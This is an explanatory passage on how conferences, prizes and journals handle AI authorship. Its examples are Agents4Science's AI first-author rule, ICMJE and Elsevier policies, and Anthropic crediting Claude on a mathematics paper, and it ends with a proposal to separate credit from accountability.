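Entrants have little reason to hide their use of AI when a contest requires it. *When AI Magic Meets Creative Writing* (2026) describes a Japanese prize, held since 2022, for stories and poems written with the tool AI Noberisuto. In October 2025, Stanford researchers held Agents4Science, an online scientific conference that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. AI systems also reviewed the papers, and human experts assessed the best ones.

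People could be co-authors, but they had to rate how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from AI, on a scale from human-generated to AI-generated. Researchers who had relied heavily on AI therefore had no reason to understate its share, though some may have exaggerated it to suit the event. The declarations are useful for studying how scientists work with AI when they are free to admit it, but they are weak evidence of how many would admit it to an ordinary journal.

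Ordinary journals generally refuse to name AI as an author. The ICMJE, whose guidance many medical journals follow, says that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Elsevier lets authors use AI under human control, but holds them accountable for the result and tells them to check the AI's output, including references, which may be fabricated. The Hoshi award's demand for a guardian or agent met a similar need for somebody to answer the organisers' questions.

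The rule works well when a person directs the research and can defend it. It works less well when AI does nearly all the work, because a list of human authors may mislead readers about who did the research. Anthropic avoided this by signing its paper on the invariant subspace problem "Claude, Anthropic". Listing only the researchers who checked the argument and improved the writing might have led readers to think they had found the proof.

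An author's name on a mathematical paper serves at least two purposes. It gives credit for the idea and identifies someone who will answer for mistakes. Claude can plausibly be credited with an idea, at least as a description of what happened, but it can't be embarrassed by an error or lose a job over a copied idea. The Lean proof verifies the theorem but not the credit given to earlier work, so a person or company still has to take responsibility for that. Journals could separate credit from responsibility by requiring every paper to name an accountable person or organisation and state plainly who or what found the main idea.
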